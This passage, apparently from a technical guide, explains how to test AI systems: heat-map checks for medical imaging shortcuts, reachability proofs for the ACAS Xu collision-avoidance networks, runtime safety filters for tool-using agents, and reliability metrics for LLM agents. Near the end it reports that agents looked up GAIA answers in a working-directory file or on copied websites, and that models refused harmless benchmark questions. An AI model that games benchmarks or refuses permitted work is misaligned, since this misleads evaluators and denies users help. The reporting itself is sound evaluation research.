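*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reasonably objects that the test's original experiments ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, which put some methods at a disadvantage. The same method can also do well on one network and task and badly on another. A failure therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights, but it is a good reason not to use that method's maps as evidence until someone has explained the failure. A provider should run the test on its own network, because a pass on a different network is weak evidence that the method works on this one.

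### The human judge

Even when a map is accurate, someone must decide whether it is acceptable. Each result holds for only one input, and the 2025 ISO/IEC draft warns that generalising from it amplifies that person's bias. For example, a radiologist might accept 20 maps that highlight the diaphragm because the lungs are close by. If the provider then concludes that the network is sound for 100,000 patients, it applies one radiologist's lenient judgement to all of them.

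A heat map can also match expert opinion while the model remains biased. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but experiments still showed bias from the database.

Part of the explanation may be that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. This is even more of a problem in pathology, because the stain colours the whole tile. If a map highlights a group of tumour cells, a pathologist can't tell from it whether the network is responding to their shape or to the particular purple that one laboratory produces.

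The judge can also be too strict. De Jong and colleagues note that some pathology models detect patterns that pathologists struggle to see, such as signs of a genetic feature called microsatellite instability. A pathologist might reject such a cue simply because it is unfamiliar. AESIA recommends relevance mainly for tasks that a person could also do, which avoids some of these cases. For the others, a laboratory test of the genetic feature can show whether the model's answers are right, but not which part of the image should have mattered.

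### Changing the suspected cue

The most direct check is to change the cue and leave everything else alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. This doesn't depend on a heat map being accurate. It also measures how much the score changes after a swap, so a test can set a limit on that change. The control patches are important because any clumsy edit to an image might change a network's output.

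Pathologists can do something similar with stains. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate changes of known size in the standard tissue stain, so a tester can state exactly how much the colour changed. Some results are encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours while varying the staining and the scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

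Another option is to control the training data. An embedding that contains the hospital's identity does no harm if the classifier built on it doesn't use that information, and Grisi and colleagues tested when this happens. They trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, then strengthened the link in steps until one fully determined the other. They kept the number of images and each hospital's share constant. Models whose embeddings grouped tiles by tissue lost less accuracy than those that grouped them by hospital, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. A hospital signature in the embedding is therefore a risk, and the damage it does depends on the data the next developer uses.

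Grisi and colleagues measure the loss as a share of the performance above chance, because a relative drop doesn't account for what guessing would achieve. In a test with two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% are both relative drops of about 17%, but the first classifier has lost everything it had learned and the second only about a third.

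All these checks require someone to suspect a particular cue first. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't detect a cue that nobody has labelled. The networks described in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* have the same limit, because each detects one specific shortcut in a COVID-19 dataset. They detected shortcuts based on differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain a shortcut of some other type.

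### Testing at new hospitals

Testing a network at a new hospital can reveal a problem without anyone having to guess which cue the network relies on, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the network relied on a marker that the new hospital doesn't use, its performance falls, as it did in the COVID-19 study.

A good result on an external test is harder to interpret than a bad one, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at both familiar and new hospitals. If radiographers at both tend to X-ray very ill patients from the front, a network can use the direction as a clue to COVID-19 and pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, even though half of it remained at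 the new hospitals. A provider should choose test hospitals that differ in the suspected cues, since adding more hospitals with the same habits does little to expose shortcuts.

### Explanations with guarantees

DeGrave and colleagues preferred Expected Gradients partly because it is one of a group of attribution methods that provably give importance to pixels that affect the output and none to pixels that don't. This guarantee covers how the method divides credit among pixels, not whether the network uses the right ones, and the result still depends on the choice of reference image.

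A *formal explanation* is a set of inputs that guarantees the output whatever values the other inputs take. In the first example, suppose the network reports COVID-19 at any score above 0.5. With the marker present, the score is 0.7 or 0.9, so the marker alone guarantees the diagnosis. With the lung finding present, the score is 0.3 or 0.9, so the finding alone does not guarantee it. The formal explanation is therefore the marker by itself, and the tester can reach that result without having to judge heat maps.

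For a real X-ray, the proof would have to cover every possible value of all the other pixels, which is far beyond the small changes that verifiers handle best. A narrower property is easier to prove, for example that no change to the corner containing the marker can change the label. The simplest solution may be to crop that corner before the image reaches the network, but this only works for cues confined to a separate part of the image, so it can't remove a stain.

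### Should the models vote?

AESIA points out that two models can rank the inputs differently and both be valid. It therefore wants any procedure for comparing models to include a way of settling such differences, and suggests a vote.

When networks rely on different cues, the provider often doesn't need to decide which cue is right. One network might give most weight to cloudy patches low in the lungs and another to patches near the outer edges. If a radiologist accepts both as signs of the disease, both networks pass, and the provider can choose between them on accuracy. A network that relies on a hospital marker fails, even if every other network relies on the same marker.

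Taking a vote among networks helps when they make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues' simpler networks performed worse at new hospitals, as their main one did. The team created and audited hundreds of models to account for chance in training, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. A vote among networks like these could easily rank the marker first.

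Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. Two models that disagree produce a tie, and three can produce a cycle. If three models rank inputs as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, different majorities put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

AESIA's suggestion makes more sense for the human judges. Several radiologists could each write down which cues should matter before they see any heat maps, and the provider could use the majority view as its reference. This would reduce the effect of one person's bias, but not of a mistaken belief they all share. When two networks still disagree about a cue that the radiologists consider doubtful, the provider will learn more by changing that cue in the images and checking the effect at a suitable new hospital than by taking a vote.

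## Reachability: a neural network that steers aircraft away from collision

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system gives new advice every second, and each piece of advice changes the situation the next one must handle. The aircraft may therefore collide even if every turn looks sensible by itself. The tests described so far can miss this because they examine one output at a time. A reachability criterion covers the whole sequence by specifying the states the system must never enter, or those it must reach.

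The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes too close. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Even thinned by a factor of about 180, the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

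There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five options: "clear of conflict" (do nothing), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

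### Proofs about single decisions

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an exact solver and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Two require that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks that the researchers checked.

When the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score, but the solver found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers considered this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. They treated a counterexample to another property as a real fault. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, a network should output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict", but one network could output something else. This did not match the table, so they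 planned to retrain the network.

The ten properties are still a standard test for verifiers, and the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes 186 tasks based on them. But each property covers only one run of one network. A proof that the network advises a turn when the intruder is dead ahead doesn't show that the turn comes early enough or that the next advice won't undo it. Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether the advice prevents collisions.

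### The loop and the reachable set

AESIA describes reachability as accuracy over many steps, in a loop where the system perceives its environment, acts, and perceives the result. For ACAS Xu, the *state* consists of the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, plus the previous advice. The sensors measure the state, a network picks a turn, the aircraft fly for a second, and the cycle repeats from the new state.

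The *reachable set* contains every state that the system could be in after a given number of steps. To calculate it, a tester:

1. starts with all the permitted initial states
2. takes every output that the network can give in those states
3. adds every possible response of the environment, such as a gust of wind or a late turn
4. uses the resulting states as the starting point for the next step, and repeats.

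Let *R*ₖ be the reachable set after *k* steps, and let *F*(*x*, *u*, *w*) be the state that follows from state *x*, output *u* and response *w*. Then *R*ₖ₊₁ contains *F*(*x*, *u*, *w*) for every *x* in *R*ₖ, every *u* the network can give at *x*, and every possible *w*.

If the aim is to avoid failure states, the system passes when none of these sets contains one. If the aim is to arrive at a goal, every state in the final set must be a goal state, because otherwise some sequences would miss the goal.

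Most tools can't calculate the sets exactly, so they use slightly larger ones. As with the interval method, if the larger set contains a failure state, the result is inconclusive until someone finds an actual sequence that leads there.

### The same error in two vehicles

Suppose a vehicle should stay 10 metres behind another, and any gap below 5 metres is in the collision zone. The gap starts within 4 metres of its target, and at each step the controller adds an error of at most 1 metre. Before each new error is added, the existing deviation is halved in one version of the following vehicle and multiplied by 1.1 in another. The table gives the largest possible deviation in metres.

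| Step | Deviation halves | Deviation grows by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 10.5 |

The first vehicle never reaches the collision zone because its largest deviation falls towards 2 metres. The second can be 4.6 metres from the vehicle in front after one step and could hit it after four.

The controller's error is at most 1 metre in both cases, so a sensitivity test with that limit would pass both. A stricter limit wouldn't help the second vehicle, because even with no controller error, a deviation of 4 metres grows to 4.4, 4.8 and then 5.3 metres. In the first vehicle, the error could be as large as 2.5 metres before the collision zone came within reach. A sensitivity test therefore can't replace a reachability analysis, though it can take its threshold from one.

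### Unsafe sequences in an early prototype

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the 45 networks keep aircraft apart when they run in a loop. They made generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a failure state as one in which the aircraft had no vertical separation and were less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Each encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart.

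They worked backwards from the failures. After dividing the failure states into about 1.27 million small sets, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second before entering each set. They ran the networks on those earlier states to check whether the resulting advice would have led to the failure. If so, they went back another second, and continued until no earlier states remained or they reached a possible start of an encounter. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

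In less than a minute, the search usually found a sequence from a normal start to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replayed such sequences on the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened.

In one of them, the networks cause the near miss. A drone is flying at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) when an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 1,200 km/h). Judging from their starting positions, the intruder would miss the drone by about 4,300 feet if the drone flew straight on. But after seven seconds the networks turn the drone right, and they keep it turning for nearly a minute, back into the intruder's path. The aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

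Another sequence suggests a fault in how the system represents direction. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. At that point, the angle for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near-collision.

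They tested a neural compression of an early prototype, not a product in service or the system specified in the current ACAS Xu standard (ED-275/DO-386). The sequences also don't show that the prototype would do more harm than good. Developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulated encounters. A system that prevents most near-collisions can do well on that measure even if it causes a few new ones.

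Bak and Tran did prove safety under some conditions. With the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no route to a near-collision. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so a provider relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. The proof also has little practical value because few drones reach even the lower speed, about 1,100 km/h. At 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again.

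The result also depends on what the intruder may do. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already proved that a simpler set of networks keeps aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart when both speeds are fixed and the intruder is slightly slower. The proof failed when they allowed slightly more variation in how the aircraft moved. It also failed when they gave both aircraft the same speed, partly because the overestimated sets included positions closer than the intruder could really reach. No such proof is possible in general against an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the drone, because the intruder can chase it. No system can therefore pass a criterion that covers all intruders, and passing one that covers only intruders flying straight proves little about real traffic, so a provider has to state which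 intruders the criterion covers.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes a different remedy for networks that disagree with the table. The developer keeps the network but stores the correct advice for every entry it gets wrong. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and for horizontal advice the combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table. This guarantees that the compressed system agrees with the table at every entry, but the developer still needs a closed-loop test to check whether the table's advice prevents collisions.

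### What random simulation misses

Bak and Tran also looked for near-collisions by random simulation. They ran 150 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 150 million in which the vertical separation shrank. At the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. With shrinking separation, about one in 21 million did, or roughly seven in total.

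An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them had been of the second kind, drawn in the same way, the evaluation would have had about a 93% chance of finding no near-collisions.

The simulations were also misleading about which encounters are dangerous. In every simulated near-collision, the drone was flying at less than 453 feet per second. A provider who saw only these results might have set a minimum speed of 500 feet per second and considered the problem solved. The backward search found near-collisions at 882 feet per second when the two aircraft were at the same altitude, and at 964 feet per second when their vertical separation was shrinking.

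Random simulation misses these cases because the speeds, angles and starting distance must all fall within narrow ranges. When the altitudes differ, the aircraft must also lose their vertical separation just as their paths cross. Multi-level splitting, the technique for estimating rare label changes in police reports, should work better here because the shrinking distance between the aircraft shows which sequences are getting closer to failure.

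Simulation can estimate how often failures happen, whereas a reachability proof doesn't distinguish a one-in-21-million sequence from a daily occurrence. But the estimate is only as realistic as the simulated encounters. Bak and Tran drew speeds evenly from the whole permitted range, so their rates don't predict how often near-collisions would happen in real airspace.

### The current scale of closed-loop proofs

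Closed-loop proofs are still limited to small networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 control problems. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, whereas tools that verify single outputs can handle some very large image classifiers. One reason is that any overestimate at one step becomes part of the starting set for the next, so errors can build up.

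In one of the problems, which resembles the vehicle example, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. For five seconds, the gap between them must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that the network controlling the rear car keeps this gap, and each took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

Other problems were much harder. For a drone that has to settle at a given height, one tool needed 33 seconds, another needed almost an hour, and a third couldn't find a proof for the full range of starting positions. No tool produced a full proof for a docking spacecraft. Its simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated sets grew too large to be useful.

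The way developers train a controller can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. In one problem, a robot has to steer around an obstacle and arrive at a goal, so the criterion includes both states to avoid and states to reach. A tool called CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, trained on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

The comparison also includes VerticalCAS, a relative of the ACAS Xu networks that advises aircraft to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it. For most advice, the pilot can choose from up to three accelerations, which allows as many as 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. The tools analysed simpler cases in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together. With the middle acceleration,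 three tools proved safety for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. These proofs don't cover a pilot who varies the choice of acceleration.

The violations are less alarming than they sound, because the requirement forbids any vertical gap of 100 feet or less during the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. At 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest climb in the model can't keep the gap above 100 feet, so no network could pass. Before attributing a violation to the network, a tester should check that some sequence of actions could have met the requirement.

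### Software agents

An agent built on a language model works in a similar loop. It receives a goal, calls a tool such as a file system or a payment service, reads the result and chooses the next call. Its goal states might include a cancelled booking with the correct refund, and its failure states might include a deleted database.

The third step of the calculation is difficult because it requires every possible response of the environment. Engineers have equations for how an aircraft turns, but not for how a website or a customer will react. Any proof therefore applies to a simplified model of the environment, and someone has to decide what to leave out.

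One approach is to write rules about the sequence of tool calls. *Soteria* (2026) defines the goal as a condition on the final state of the environment and applies safety rules to the steps that lead there. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after it has looked up the same reservation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to data, labelling some of it as private and checking that it can't reach an unauthorised tool. Such rules don't require predicting how a customer will behave, but they only prevent failures that somebody thought to write down.

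*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) instead estimates which internal states of the language model lead to harmful responses, which it treats as the failure states. The boundary between harmful and harmless responses can come from a classifier trained on example data, in which case the estimates are only as reliable as that classifier. The method covers what the model writes but not what happens after a tool call.

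A third option is to limit the probability of failure. *ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent and its environment as a system that moves between states at random. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) also calculate an upper bound on the risk. They describe the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory, and use logs of earlier tasks to estimate how often each call leads from one state to another. A filter then lists the calls that the agent may make in each state, and always allows it to stop and hand over to a person.

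The bound assumes that the agent makes the worst permitted choice at every step. Suppose the filter allows a call that has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, and a task has 20 steps. An agent that made this call every time would cause harm in about 18% of tasks, so the filter fails if the limit is 5%. Because the bound covers the worst agent, the provider doesn't have to recalculate it after replacing the language model. Baheri and Wei tried their filter with seven agents, six of them built on language models, and saw no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs.

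The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. The chosen facts must capture everything that affects what a call does next, apart from a small error that the provider declares and adds to the bound. The engineer must list every possible result of each call. The environment must respond the same way whichever agent makes the call, so the guarantee does not cover a fraudster who recognises a particular model and changes tactics.

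The method also needs a lot of data. Suppose there are 20 combinations of state and call, and one call has three possible results, one of them harmful. If 1,000 logged uses of that call contain no harmful result, Baheri and Wei's formula still gives an upper bound of about 6% on the probability of harm, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take nearly four million logged uses. For rare but irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, it will usually be easier to remove the call from the filter's list and have a person make it.

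## Reliability across repeated runs: AI agents

An agent built on a language model can handle the same request differently from one run to the next. An airline's service agent might approve a refund in three runs and deny it in two, with the same customer record and refund policy each time. A reliability criterion limits such variation. Standards bodies define reliability in several ways, but here it means that the agent gets consistent, intended results when it repeats a task.

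*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) develops twelve reliability metrics. The final version adds newer models to those in the February 2026 version and covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

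The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding on busy servers, so agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

The metrics fall into four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
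- **Robustness** covers how much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or users word their requests differently.
- **Predictability** covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm this could do.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Let *p* be an agent's success rate on one task. Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

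Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task in 80% of runs. Each task scores 1 for A and (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Chance of five successes in five runs, averaged over tasks | 80% | 33% | 0% |

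Agent A is easier to manage. Once the airline knows which requests A can't handle, it can send them to staff. B could fail on any request, even one it handled correctly in testing.

A five-run test makes B look better than it is. On about a third of tasks, B will succeed all five times by luck, and those tasks will appear perfectly consistent. Its expected score is therefore about 0.49, but it would settle near 0.36 with many more runs.

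The February version of the metric had a bigger problem because its formula overestimated the variation between runs, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the researchers publish their results. Any task without a unanimous result scored zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Several readers spotted the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above. Comparing consistency scores therefore requires knowing which version they come from.

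The last column of the table shows why a consistency requirement also needs a minimum accuracy. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and some real agents combine low accuracy with fairly high consistency. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench and an outcome consistency of 0.76. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate of the 15 agents solved 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten others.

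A provider could set separate minimums for accuracy and consistency, or a single minimum for the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five runs. The single minimum is enough because an agent can't score well on that measure without being both accurate and consistent. But a low score doesn't show which of the two is lacking, so the provider should still record accuracy and consistency separately.

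Consistency in the steps an agent takes is less clearly desirable. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. This variation makes an agent's work harder to audit, but it may also mean the agent can find another route when the first is blocked. A provider of a brainstorming tool might even want outcomes to vary.

### Accuracy under faults

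The robustness metrics are ratios. For tool faults, the formula is:

Fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, up to a maximum of 1

If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% when its tools sometimes fail, its fault robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. A test based on this ratio should also require a minimum accuracy, because an agent can score a perfect 1 while failing most tasks. Claude 3 Haiku did so on τ-bench, where it solved 20% of tasks both with and without faults.

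Most agents scored close to 1 for faults, but the test may have been too easy. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of faults remain after all three attempts (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. If the real code works this way, an agent that makes ten calls per task would see no errors in about four out of five tasks.

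Agents also handled changes in data format well, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00". Rewording the request affected their performance more, especially on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to run the wrong web search. Such mistakes are less likely on τ-bench, where agents have a limited choice of actions.

### Does the agent know when it has failed?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its answer, from 0 to 100. They used these scores to measure calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, so an agent should succeed on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, also known as the AUC. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

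Discrimination matters more for an airline that wants staff to check doubtful cases. Suppose the agent handles 100 requests and gets 20 wrong. If every failure has a lower confidence score than every success, staff can catch all 20 errors by checking the 20 least confident cases. If confidence is unrelated to success, checking those 20 cases will catch about four errors.

Recent models are better calibrated, but their discrimination hasn't improved reliably. On GAIA it stagnated or got worse, so the newer agents' confidence matches their overall success rate more closely but is no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

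An agent can have a high overall predictability score even when its confidence doesn't help staff find its errors. The score is 1 minus the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so higher is better. An agent with 80% accuracy that reports 80% confidence after every task scores 0.84, even though staff can't use that constant figure to tell which tasks failed. The most accurate agent in the tracker, also at 80%, had a discrimination of 0.54 and scored 0.81, which is lower than if it had reported 80% confidence every time. A provider who plans to rely on human checks should therefore set a separate threshold for discrimination.

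### Safety as a separate score

To calculate safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible harm in the other 1% still scores 0.99.

On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these scores also depend on how reliable its judgments are.

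### How reliability has moved relative to accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All were much more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Scores also vary by benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's consistency as 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other.

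The comparison between the two trends is weaker than it looks, because overall reliability scores fall in a narrow range. The least accurate agent, which failed five tasks out of six, still scored 0.69 for reliability, while the best scored 0.87. An agent that failed every task and reported the failure each time would get perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability, so reliability can hardly rise as steeply as accuracy. The four most accurate agents were also the four most reliable, so the two measures are clearly related.

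Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability if that accuracy is below 100%. The researchers accept that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, since an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks.

The earlier GAIA results also need some caution because the researchers discovered that agents could reach the correct answers through a file in their working directory or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They closed these routes for the final version. An agent that looks up the answers will seem both accurate and consistent, but it may be neither on tasks where it can't look them up, such as helping an airline's customers.

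The tracker's newest model dates from May 2026, so the tracker doesn't cover the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 series. The best evidence on those models comes from simpler tasks.

### Elementary tasks, repeated

*Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 short questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Google researchers gave every question six times to each of 18 models, which had no access to tools.

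The strictest measure, called "family pass^4", is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This chance is 1 with six correct runs and 5/15, or a third, with five. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one wrong answer in 24 runs cuts it from 1 to a third.

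The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 on the strict measure. Part of that gap came from refusals to answer harmless questions, which also count as failures.

Two models in the results resemble agents A and B. GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more questions than GPT-6.2 Astra when only one of four attempts had to be right (98.4% against 97.9%). When all four had to be right, Astra solved more (97.5% against 95.8%). Almost all of Astra's failures are on questions it gets wrong every time, which makes it more like agent A.

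This clustering also explains why Astra did so well on the strict measure. If its errors had been independent, a model with its 97.8% accuracy would have got 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). Its actual score was 92.4%. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

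Repeated runs and variants reveal different problems. In most of the four-question families where a leading model made any error, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Repeating one of those three would not have revealed the error. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% doesn't mean that models fail on 14% of everyday requests. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, but nobody tested them on repeats and variants, so the results don't show that people are more reliable than models. The benchmark is good for finding weaknesses, but a provider also needs to know how often customers will run into them.

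### Failure per demand

Classical reliability engineering deals with this by weighting failures by use. A "demand" is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, and the *operational profile* is the share of demands of each kind. The probability of failure per demand is then:

Probability of failure = sum of (share of demands × failure rate) over all kinds of demand

Suppose two airlines use the same agent, with the same failure rate for each kind of request (all figures are invented).

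| Request | Failure rate | Share at airline 1 | Share at airline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a flight | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Refund a ticket | 4% | 25% | 20% |
| Book for a group | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall probability of failure** | | **2.7%** | **11.1%** |

The agent is four times as likely to fail at the second airline. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type of request would give a failure rate of 8.3%, which is wrong for both airlines. If failures are independent, the chance of handling 100 requests without a failure is only about 6%, even at the first airline.

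Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues on these grounds that a reliability figure makes sense only for specified users and conditions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with two sets of reading questions. Changing the mix of questions from the two sets strongly affected the estimated reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was much better at one set than the other, but made little difference to that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose performance was more even.

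Weighting also changes which faults are worth fixing. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten in the same period.

The same approach can combine the robustness tests of earlier sections into one figure. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided a classifier's possible inputs into small cells, estimated how robust the classifier was in each, and weighted the results by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. A cell where the classifier is fragile therefore adds nothing to the probability of failure if its inputs never occur in use.

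### Whether the classical definition fits agents

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability can apply to agents yet. The definition requires a clear idea of failure, but an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. It also requires a list of the demands a system will face, but an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. It assumes fixed operating conditions, but the software and data around an agent keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their metrics for use while engineers work out the theory.

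Zhao thinks the concepts still apply and only the modelling is harder. This seems right for an agent with a narrow job. An airline, for example, has logs of what customers ask for, and it can count a refund issued without an identity check as a failure even if the money went to the right person. Rabanser and colleagues' doubts carry more weight for a general assistant, because its provider can't list its tasks in advance.

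Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, find that most classical reliability methods carry over with some reinterpretation. Retraining a model or tightening its permissions counts as a repair. Engineers can measure exposure in tool calls or hours of work instead of miles or operating hours. They need a measure of exposure because ten reported failures could come from 1,000 tasks or a million. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to answer and hands the case to a person.

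### Failures that are not independent

Repeated runs of one task are not independent demands. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *More Agents, More Reliable?* with an agent that reads official web pages and lists the hazard warnings for a chemical. They tested three models on nine chemicals, ten times each.

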